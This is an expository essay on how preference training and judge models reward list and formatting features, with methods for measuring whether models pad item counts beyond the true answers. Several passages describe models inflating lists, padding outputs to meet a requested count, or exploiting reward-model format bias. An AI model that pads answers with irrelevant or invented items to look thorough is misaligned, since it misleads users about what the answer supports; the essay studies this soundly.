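# How Rater Preferences Shape the Number and Form of Items in AI Answers

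## Preference training and the form of an answer

Companies that build AI assistants train their language models partly on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then pushes the model towards answers like those picked. Researchers call the classic version reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whoever compares the answers reacts to their form as well as their content, so the training may also teach conventions of form, such as using a list where a sentence would do, giving a usual number of items, adding headers, or ending with a block of references. A model that has learned these conventions may follow them even when it has too little relevant content to fill them.

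Take the question of why people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon. One answer might run: "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, so the same face always points our way. Earth's gravity slowed its spin into that match long ago." Another might look like this:

> **Main causes**
>
> 1. Synchronous rotation: the Moon spins once per orbit.
> 2. Tidal locking: Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin to match.
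>
> **Other key factors**
>
> 3. Orbital period: one orbit takes about 27 days.
> 4. Gravitational attraction: Earth's gravity keeps the Moon in orbit.
> 5. Distance: the Moon is about 384,000 km away on average.

A hurried rater might well choose the list, because it looks more thorough and is easy to skim. A rater who checks it for errors will find none, and only someone who asks whether each item explains anything will notice that the last three don't. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives a milder example, in which the bare answer "Paris" loses to a version that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. Some readers would want the extras and some wouldn't, but the rater's choice looks the same either way.

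### From a comparison to a score

This training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but telling a better answer from a worse one is fairly easy, and much easier than writing a good one. Lambert gives this rationale for the whole approach in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

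Raters often mark their preference on a graded scale, with five points if the developer allows ties or eight if not. Most developers then keep only which answer won, so an answer that is slightly better because it is tidier usually gets the same label as one that is much better because the other was wrong. Meta used the size of the preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

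Many of the raters are paid professionals, and some are ordinary users who are shown two replies in a chat product and choose between them. Human data is expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract at around $500,000. Many teams therefore use a judge model, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a rater. Outsiders don't know the mix of human and machine labels behind the latest models.

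To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that A beats B at *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, this becomes the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

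When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring answer has about a 62% chance. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert treats the formula as an approximation that happened to work early on and stayed in use.

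A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Typically it is a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number at the end of an answer. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the rater chose the Moon list, but the reward model currently scores it 0.5 below the two sentences. The model then gives the rater's choice a probability of 38%, for a loss of 0.97. Training adjusts the weights to widen the gap in the list's favour, and once the list stands 0.5 ahead, the loss has fallen to 0.47. Over many thousands of pairs, any feature that helps to tell winners from losers can come to raise the score. One number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length all together, along with whatever the raters' backgrounds and the labelling interface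 contributed.

### From a score to behaviour

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant itself to earn high scores, with a brake:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{drift from the reference model}$$

The reference model is the assistant before this stage. Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A small β lets the model drift further to raise its score.

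Four procedures come up again and again in research on formatting:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) has the model write answers, gets a score for each from the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely in small, bounded steps.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) does without a separate reward model. It trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.
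- **Online DPO** repeats this in rounds. The current model writes new answers, a reward model picks winners and losers among them, and the next round trains on those.
- **Best-of-n sampling** changes no weights at all. The model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

DPO is also subject to the problem of a flawed reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO treats β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer as an implicit reward, and fits that reward to the labels with the same logistic loss. If form predicts which answer raters prefer, DPO can lower its loss by using form.

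There is also reason to expect preference training to change the form of answers before their content. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can raise its score much more easily by changing its format than by improving its content. This seems right, because bold type takes only a few characters and works on any topic, while stating a hard fact correctly requires knowledge the model may not have. The concern is greatest for PPO and online DPO, where the reward model keeps scoring new answers from the model, so a small bias in the scores has many chances to affect training.

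Preference pairs now supply only part of the training signal. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change since 2022, when the recipe went from example answers to a reward model to reinforcement learning. DPO spread in 2024, large-scale training on reasoning followed in 2025, and recipes in 2026 merge many specialist models into one. Much of the newer reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify, such as a match with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Such a check doesn't reward headers unless a developer adds a reward for them. But for open-ended questions, developers have turned to rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that a judge model assesses one at a time. The result therefore depends heavily on the judge model, including any bias it has toward lists.

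### Why one label cannot separate form from content

Suppose the score difference between two answers, one of them a list, is the sum of a content part and a form part, and the total is 0.5 in favour of the list. The list might gain all 0.5 from better content and nothing from its form. It might gain 0.1 from content and 0.4 from form. Or it might lose 0.3 on content and gain 0.8 from form. The list's predicted chance of winning is 62% in all three cases, and a single label gives even less information than that probability because it records only which answer won.

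More labels help when content and form vary independently across the pairs, but often they vary together. If careful answers in the data also tend to have more structure, a reward model can predict the labels about as well from the structure as from the care. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a problem of causal inference. No analysis of the labels can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and if the features mostly occur together, separating their effects takes a lot of data.

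Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran their experiment on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each answer has scores for several qualities. They generated labels by a known rule that gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions, then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training pairs. On new pairs of the same kind as the training data, the reward models' accuracy hardly changed, going from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where the two qualities favored different answers, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% as the correlation rose, with 50% being chance. A developer who tested only on the familiar kind of pair would have missed most of the damage. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem isn't far-fetched. Neither quality concerned formatting, so applying the result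 to lists is an analogy, but a fairly close one, since Kobalczyk and van der Schaar name length and formatting among the features that a reward model can mistake for the real cause.

Collecting more pairs from the same source does not stop irrelevant features from gaining weight, at least in the simplified model that Moya and colleagues analyse, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. They describe two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight. Winning answers may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with real quality and so partly predict which answer wins. Both are properties of the population the pairs come from, so a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise.

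Counterfactual pairs, in which two answers have the same content but different forms, do help. Showing them to raters or a reward model isolates the effect of form on preference. Developers can also train on these pairs as ties, labelling each version the winner half the time, which discourages the model from relying on the difference in form.

Raters can have good reason to prefer lists. Numbered steps for assembling a bookshelf, for example, are more useful than a paragraph. The worry is that lists become a habit, used even when the question doesn't call for them.

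### The features at issue, and length

Nearly anything added to an answer makes it longer, so a preference for longer answers can look like a preference for structure. On the chat platform behind Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens (word pieces) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Each feature below can change while length stays about the same.

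| Feature | What to count | How it can differ at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a list | Yes or no | The same sentences as a paragraph or on separate lines |
| Item count | Items in the list | Three long items or six short ones |
| Headers | Heading lines | A few words spent on headings or on the text below them |
| Bold | Stretches of bold text | Identical words with or without emphasis |
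| Inline citations | Source markers right after a claim | One marker and a fuller sentence, or three markers and a shorter one |
| Reference block | A separate list of sources, and its entries | The same sources at the end or named in the text |

One way to control for length is to add it to the Bradley–Terry formula as another competitor. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Their formula includes each model's strength and the differences in length, headers, bold and lists. They divide the length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33. Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting had second-order effects. They call the work observational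 because they can't rule out that better answers may also be longer for good reasons. Scale AI's version combines all formatting elements into one count, which is enough to correct a leaderboard but can't distinguish a preference for headers from one for lists.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, distinguishes in-line citations from what it calls citation reports. In-line citations let a reader check one claim at a time, while citation reports are separate lists of references that accompany the text. Many products show both. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine assistants in July 2025. All nine used inline references, six also had sidebars and five also had footers. Claude gave exactly 10 references every time, while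 ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1. Ouyang and Narechania suspect that Claude's 10 was a hard-coded setting. A constant item count may therefore come from the software around a model rather than from rater preferences.

The 12 students in the same study hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system, yet they were mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that references can affect how an answer looks without anyone opening them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the number of citations sways votes even when the cited pages don't support the claims.

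This section first covers what raters and judge models reward in an answer's form, apart from its length and quality. It then covers what models learn from those rewards, whether they keep using the learned form on questions that need only a sentence, and whether they fill it with irrelevant or invented items when the true ones run out. Researchers have measured the preferences for lists and citations well, and they have directly tested what models do when a prompt asks for more items than exist. But the claim that preference training causes models to invent items rests mostly on inference. A model that pads a list to ten may have learned from ratings to produce ten items, or it may be following a prompt that asked for ten.

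## What it means for form to override content, and how to measure it

Only two of the five items in the previous section's Moon list explained anything. One such list proves little, since any writer can produce a bad list. If there were a habit, the number of items would hardly change across many questions, even though the right number varied.

The true count *n* is the number of items that correctly answer a question, or that a source document contains. The delivered count *m* is the number of substantive items in the model's answer. Form overrides content to the extent that *m* fails to follow *n* when only *n* varies and the type of question and wording of the prompt stay the same. For example, given "List all the requests in this email", a model that follows content returns one item for an email with one request and five for an email with five. If the model returns three items both times,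 form has overridden content. Question type and wording must stay the same because both can change *m* for good reasons. Recipes need more steps than password resets, and "name a few" invites fewer items than "list everything".

Suppose a model answers four questions of one type whose true counts are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and it delivers 4, 4, 5 and 7 items. The least-squares slope of *m* on *n* is

$$\frac{\sum_i (n_i-\bar n)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sum_i (n_i-\bar n)^2} = \frac{13}{28.75} \approx 0.45$$

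so each extra true item brings less than half an extra delivered item. A model that delivered exactly the true items would have a slope of 1, and one that always gave five would have a slope of 0. The fitted line here is roughly *m* = 3.3 + 0.45*n*, which gives too many items when *n* is below about six and too few above that.

An answer over-counts when *m* is greater than *n*, and its excess is *m* − *n*. Three of the four answers over-count, by 3, 2 and 1. The fourth lists seven items where eight exist, so it omits at least one true item, and more if any of its seven are wrong.

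Reporting the slope and the over-count rate together is useful because each can miss a problem that the other reveals. A model that always adds two items has a perfect slope of 1 but over-counts every time. If a model instead gives five items for every question with six to ten true ones, it never over-counts, but its slope is zero because its item count doesn't vary with *n*. Random errors in the researcher's true counts also pull the slope towards zero, which can make a model that follows content appear to follow it only partly.

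Nothing in this definition says where a habit came from.

### Hard cases

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has a true count of one, but the answer "Canberra or Sydney" gives two items. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a set of research tasks for web-searching agents, treats that answer as a failure, along with "Brazil and Italy" as the winner of the 1994 World Cup. A response that gives Canberra and then three sentences about the city's history has too much text but still only one item, so *m* is 1.

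Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure that surplus text. They write the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and count how many more characters the model uses. If the shortest answer is "Canberra", the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." scores 29. Hardly anyone would object to that sentence, so small scores don't mean much. But without some baseline, the length a hard question needs would look like padding.

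One question can't show that form overrides content, because the number of correct items has to vary. A fairer test would ask, in otherwise identical words, for the men's World Cup winners from 1994 to 1996 (one) and from 1990 to 1998 (three).

A request for tips on sleeping better has no correct number of items, so seven tips are neither too many nor too few. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of factual questions with list answers, leaves out subjective "top 10" questions for a similar reason. If a model gives seven tips on sleep, seven on job interviews and seven on houseplants, it probably has a default count of seven. That is a habit of form, but without a true count nobody can tell whether it overrode the content. A researcher can create a true count by giving the model a leaflet that contains four tips and asking it to list them.

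When the prompt states a count *k*, *m* should follow the smaller of *n* and *k*. If a user asks for ten US states, a model that gives ten is right even though *n* is 50. A request for ten planets of the solar system is impossible to fill, so a good answer gives eight and mentions the shortfall. A model that pads the list to ten has let form override content, even though the number came from the prompt.

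Some people would call padding the list of planets obedience. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) had to decide whether such padding is correct, because their experiments gave an instruction to list all the items of some kind in a document, while the output schema, a machine-readable description of the format, could require a minimum number of entries. They ruled that a correct output follows the instruction and stops when the true items run out. They argue that an instruction concerns the document in hand, while a developer writes the schema once, before seeing any document. A padded list also passes every format check and is still wrong. I think most readers would agree that their best argument is that any filler, even invented items, would be acceptable if the minimum took priority. Their main measure doesn't depend on the ruling, because it only tracks how many entries the model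 adds or drops on the same document when a count is stated.

Cases where a model splits items are harder to classify. One of Barali and Paudel's documents, a passage from a novel, contains three speeches, but the schema asked for at least five. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b returned five entries by cutting two of the speeches in half. The answer over-counts, because *m* is 5 and *n* is 3, but it isn't padded with false or irrelevant material. A study of fabrication should record such cases separately, since the reader loses little from them.

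Under this definition, using a list is not a problem in itself. If a bookshelf takes six steps to assemble and the answer has six numbered steps, *m* equals *n*. Prose can also over-count, as when a paragraph announces four reasons where only two exist.

### Matching items in an answer

Equal counts don't guarantee the right items. A model asked for three World Cup winners could name three losers, and *m* would still equal *n*. To catch this, researchers match delivered items to true ones, using each true item at most once. Otherwise, "New England Patriots" and "NE Patriots" could both earn credit for the same team. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, for instance, use an algorithm to find the pairing with the greatest total overlap in wording. A judge model then grades each pair, and any unpaired delivered item counts as wrong.

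If *c* is the number of correct matches, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{m}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

Precision is the share of an answer's items that are true, and recall is the share of all true items that the answer includes. The answer about the novel gives five items, including all three true ones, so its precision is 0.60, its recall is 1.00 and its F1 is 0.75. An answer that gives three of five true items and nothing else has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.60 and the same F1. F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer adds false items or leaves out true ones.

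Gupta and colleagues handle this by adding a separate category for answers that contain every true item plus at least one wrong one, which they regard as hedging. An agent searching the web often can't tell whether it has found everything, so it may add doubtful candidates to avoid missing a true one. Hedging and a habit of giving five items are different causes of over-counting, and a slope can help distinguish them. A habit would keep the total steady as *n* changes, while hedging should add more items where the search is more uncertain.

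The counts alone limit how well an answer can score. In the earlier example of four questions, these are the best possible results, assuming that the model made no other mistakes:

| True count *n* | Delivered count *m* | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Matching also produces errors. Barali and Paudel wrote a program that labels each entry as a true item, a fragment of one, real text of the wrong kind, or an invention. They labelled 400 entries themselves without seeing the program's labels. The program was right on 98% of the entries it labelled as true items or fragments and 85% of those it labelled as the wrong kind, but only 69% of those it labelled as inventions. So a study like theirs can measure how much a model padded more reliably than it can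 measure how much of that padding was invented.

### Why average length can mislead

Comparing average list lengths is simpler than the matching, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose four emails contain two requests each. With a plain prompt, a model returns lists of 2, 2, 2 and 14 items, for an average of 5. When the prompt asks for "up to four" requests, the model returns 4 items each time. The lower average looks like an improvement, even though the number of lists with too many items has risen from one to four.

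Average excess has the same defect, since it falls from 3 to 2. In Barali and Paudel's data, for example, prompts with "up to *k*" shortened lists on average but raised the share that over-counted from 34.5% to 42.7%. An average can fall because the model trims a few very long lists while padding many short ones.

### Counting rules

All of these numbers depend on what counts as one item, such as whether a request that the sender phrases twice is one request or two. When Barali and Paudel first counted items using one-line definitions, their counts matched their answer lists for 72.5% and 65.0% of documents. They then wrote fuller definitions for five of the document types, and in the next check, on 40 documents, their counts matched for 87.5% and 95.0%. The true count depends partly on the rules, so two studies with different rules could report different over-count rates for the same answers.

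The delivered count needs rules too. Barali and Paudel do not count near-verbatim repeats or placeholders such as "N/A", so a list of five entries with two placeholders has an *m* of 3. This seems right, because a reader who sees "N/A" can tell that the items have run out.

Some metrics can't detect padding. *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026), which measures whether small models obey explicit requests, requires "at least" the stated number of points, so an answer with seven passes when the request was for five. That rule may be good enough for catching answers that fall short, but if a developer used it as a training reward, it would never penalize extra items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's format score likewise requires at least three items, which does no harm in their benchmark because every question has at least three true answers.

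Yuan also found that software can measure form incorrectly. The original checker reported 94 violations of requests about an answer's structure, such as the number of items. An AI auditor judged 49 of these to be measurement errors, including some where the checker failed to recognise a numbered list. Yuan's corrected checker handles those cases. But when it finds no list, table or other numbering, it counts blocks of text between blank lines, so four paragraphs of prose count as four items. This would be a serious error in a study of override, because it confuses the layout of text with the number of answers.

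### Measuring preferences with regression

So far the measures describe answers. They can't show whether raters rewarded the form, and for that researchers have to study the preferences themselves.

The regression by Li and colleagues is the cheapest method, because it uses votes that people have already cast. Written out, it is

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

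Each β is the strength of a model. Each *z* is a scaled difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold or lists, and each γ is the weight of that difference, estimated from the votes. If two equally strong models give answers that differ only in lists, and the list term γ*z* is 0.3, the answer with more lists has about a 57% chance of winning.

β is a single number for all of a model's answers, so it can't reflect that one answer is better than the model's usual work. If a model uses lists mainly when it has a lot of good material, the list weight will include some of the effect of that material. Li and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed to settle such cases. Arena later added an answer's sentiment to the controls and warned of the same problem, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

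Even an accurate list weight wouldn't show that raters were wrong, since part of what the regression labels as style may be real usefulness.

### Counterfactual pairs and the second rewrite

Counterfactual pairs isolate the effect of form, and language models can write them cheaply. But the models usually also make changes the researcher didn't ask for, such as fixing typos, smoothing out sentences and adjusting the tone.

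*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. To measure how lists affect a reward model's scores, a researcher would have a language model turn a list into prose, then turn that prose back into a list, and compare the scores of the two rewritten versions. Both have been through the rewriter, so both have had their typos fixed, and the effect of fixing typos cancels out.

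Reber and colleagues show why this matters by measuring how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, and a second rewrite that started with a vowel again also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As Reber and colleagues put typos into more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

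Write *R* for the reward model's score, with a subscript for the number of rewrites a version has been through. The effect of the list form for one answer is then

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{list}_2) - R(\text{prose}_1) & \text{if the original was a list} \\ R(\text{list}_1) - R(\text{prose}_2) & \text{if the original was prose} \end{cases}$$

and the overall estimate is the average of δ over all answers. It can be more informative to average the two kinds of original separately. Answers that began as lists show what the form is worth where the writer chose it, perhaps for good reason. Answers that began as prose show what a model could gain by adding lists to text that did without them, which is closer to the worry about override.

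RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for lists. Turning a paragraph into a list tends to remove words such as "because" and "however", and turning it back means supplying them again, so this side effect doesn't cancel. A program that only adds line breaks and numbers would avoid the problem, though the results might read oddly.

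If the assumptions hold, the method shows that an answer's form causes a change in the reward model's score. On real reward models, it gave much smaller effects for length than a plain comparison of longer and shorter answers did, which suggests that part of the reported length bias comes from how researchers measured it. But Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of a model trained on its scores.

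### Skew and miscalibration

A reward model that prefers lists isn't necessarily at fault, because people may prefer them too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made counterfactual pairs with the RATE procedure and showed them to both models and people. For each pair *i*, let Δ<sub>*i*</sub> be the model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Let *h*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the majority of three people preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Over *N* pairs,

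$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\bigr|$$

where **1**[ ] is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if not. Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The right skew is whatever people's own rate is, which may be far from 50%.

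A model can prefer lists as often as people do and still disagree with them about which questions call for one. Suppose that, of ten pairs, the model prefers the list in pairs 1 to 8 and people prefer it in pairs 3 to 10. Both have a skew of 80%, but they disagree on four pairs, so miscalibration is 40%. Miscalibration can never be smaller than the gap between the two skews, but it can be much larger, as in this example, where the gap is zero.

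High skew can also occur with low miscalibration. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this for list formatting, where reward models' miscalibration was about 15%, the lowest of the five features in the study.

Both rates discard information. A score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5. Raters could also call a pair a tie, but the formula counts a tie as a preference for the version with less of the feature. With good counterfactual pairs, skew can show that form causes a model's choice. Miscalibration also compares the model with people, but it takes their majority vote as the standard. If raters choose a padded list because it looks thorough, a reward model that makes the same choice will be perfectly calibrated on that pair.

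## What raters and judge models prefer in lists and headers

Zhang and colleagues give two examples from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares other models' answers with GPT-4's. In the first, two versions of GPT-4 answered a request for five countries that start with S. One wrote an opening sentence and a numbered list: Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Syria and Serbia. The other put Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore and Senegal on a single line. Both answers were correct, but the judge preferred the list. In the second example, both answers were just the news category "Arts & Culture", and the judge preferred the one in bold.

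The pair about countries isn't a clean test, because the opening sentence may have helped the list win. And anyone who looks through thousands of pairs will find some odd choices.

### Lists among winners and losers

Counts over whole datasets are harder to cherry-pick. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the winning and losing answers in four collections of preference pairs contained a list or bold text. In each cell below, the winners' figure comes first.

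| Dataset | Who chose | Answers with a list | Answers with bold | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% | 192 / 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 198 / 175 |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 167 / 140 |

Winning answers have lists more often than losing answers in all four. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the gap is 7.2 percentage points, which means that for every 100 pairs, there were about seven more in which only the winner had a list than in which only the loser did. If 30 of every 100 pairs had a list in only one answer, the answer with the list won about 62% of them. The true number of such pairs could be higher or lower, but the two rates imply that the answer with the list won at least 55% of them.

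The winners were also longer in every dataset, so these figures can't show that the lists themselves won any votes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference for these features is typically stronger than people's. The AlpacaEval result for bold text seems to support this. The evidence for lists is weaker, since the gap in UltraFeedback is 6.6 points, slightly smaller than the gap for human voters. Comparing judges across the datasets is also risky because the prompts and answers differ. Another problem is that in AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges its own answers against those of other models. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that judge models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

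UltraFeedback's smaller gaps may come from how GPT-4 labelled it. GPT-4 scored each answer on separate qualities, such as honesty, and the answer with the higher average won. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format influences these specific ratings less than it influences a general judgment of which answer is better.

### Removing the format from an answer

Zhang and colleagues tested each formatting feature separately by removing it from answers that contained it and having models compare the two versions. They made 200 pairs per feature and counted a tie as half a win. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the win rate was 89.5% for the version with bold text and 75.75% for the version with a list. With 200 pairs, the list figure could be off by about six points either way by chance.

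The six open models in the test varied much more. They chose the list version between 50% (no preference) and 93.5% of the time, and the bold version between 37.5% and 99.25%. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, was neutral on lists at 50.5% but chose bold 98% of the time. Scoring qualities separately may therefore reduce format bias, but it doesn't remove all of it. Because preferences for lists differ so much between reward models, a developer who swaps one for another could greatly change the incentive to use lists.

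I put less weight on the list result than on the bold one. A list stripped of its numbers and line breaks can become a string of fragments, unlike a sentence that has only lost its bold, and a judge would be right to prefer the original list. The test also had no human raters, so Zhang and colleagues' evidence on human preferences comes from the Chatbot Arena figures, where answers also differ in length and content.

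### People choose lists too

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar test that included people. They used 100 questions for each of five features. The questions for testing structure were single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o wrote the answers and made a structured and a plain version of each by double rewriting. In their example, one version says that exercise improves heart health, bones and mood, and the other presents the same three benefits as a numbered list.

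Models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the majority of the three human raters chose it about as often as the reward models did. Miscalibration was about 15% for lists, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five features. This is good evidence that reward models have learned a preference for lists that people share, at least when the content stays the same.

The low disagreement is less impressive than it looks, though. Suppose that people and a reward model each chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but that their choices had nothing to do with each other. They would still disagree on only

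$$2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 19\%$$

of pairs. The observed 15% is not much better. So the result shows that reward models like lists about as often as people do, and says little about whether they can tell when a person would rather have a paragraph. There were too few pairs in which people preferred the plain version to find out.

Of the 100 pairs, 95 had a clear majority, but the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that in more than half of those 95, one of the three raters chose the other answer or called it a tie. Individual raters' preference for lists is therefore weaker than the majority votes suggest.

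The experiment's design may also have strengthened the preference. The researchers recruited participants through the survey site Prolific and told them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers and to justify each choice in writing. Someone who has to explain a choice between two answers with the same content will naturally talk about the format. People's preference for structure was stronger in the experiment than in the reward models' training data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest one reason is that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable.

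The paper's appendix gives a prompt for turning structured answers back into plain ones, but the text is that of the prompt for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error. If the researchers had used that prompt, both versions would have kept their structure, and it would be hard to explain why people and models so strongly preferred one of them.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but the pairs come from the Skywork collection, which combines several datasets made in different ways. One of them, OffsetBias, was made to correct the biases of judge models, not to record what ordinary users like. The 65.5% figure is therefore safer to read as a description of the reward models' training data than as a measure of human taste. Some of the prompts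 may also have asked for a list.

### Formatting in ordinary votes

In real use, people compare answers that differ in much more than format. The regression on Chatbot Arena votes described earlier estimates how much each feature matters in that setting. The first two rows below come from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The third comes from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, which added emojis and emotional tone to the regression in April 2025. These appear to be the latest official figures.

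| Regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 2024, formatting and length | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 2025, with emojis and tone added | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Adding length to the 2024 regression cuts the weight for lists by 72%. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain them. The weight for headers falls less, by about 45%, and by 2025 it is slightly larger than the weight for lists. I don't think that change means much, because both weights are small and the models on the site had also changed.

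These are also nearly the only figures for headers alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test headers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment used requests to make an answer "more structured", which could produce headers, lists or both.

A weight of 0.031 has a very small effect. If two equally strong models differ by one unit on the scaled list measure, the one with more lists should win 50.8% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the same difference in length. In the controlled pairs, however, the majority chose the structured answer about nine times out of ten.

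The two results are compatible if the preference for lists is common but weak. When two answers have the same content, people can choose only on format, so even a slight preference decides the vote. But if one answer is wrong or misses the point, most people presumably choose the other, regardless of format.

Liu (2026) offers some support for this in a blog post that analyses about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Eleven style features, without any information about content, were enough to rank a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the competing models were nearly equal in strength, the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, while bullets and paragraph structure became more important. Across all the votes, however, more bullets slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning. Bullets, paragraphs, bold text and word count tend to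 rise together, so a regression that includes them all can easily give one of them a small negative weight. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that voters simply reward bullets.

The tiebreaker idea matters for training because the two answers in a preference pair often come from the same model, so they are likely to be close in quality. A preference for lists or headers could therefore decide many of these pairs, even if it hardly affects a leaderboard.

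Scale AI's regression found that users prefer answers that take longer to load, which is a reason for some caution about all these weights. Users presumably don't like the wait itself. Scale AI suggests that they may associate it with more thorough work, but also says the regression may have left out something that slow answers have in common. The weight on formatting could be misleading in the same way. On the same platform, OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text where its rivals returned formatted answers, and adjusting for formatting moved it from ninth place to fifth. That is consistent with a real preference for formatted text, although o3 also differed from its rivals in other ways.

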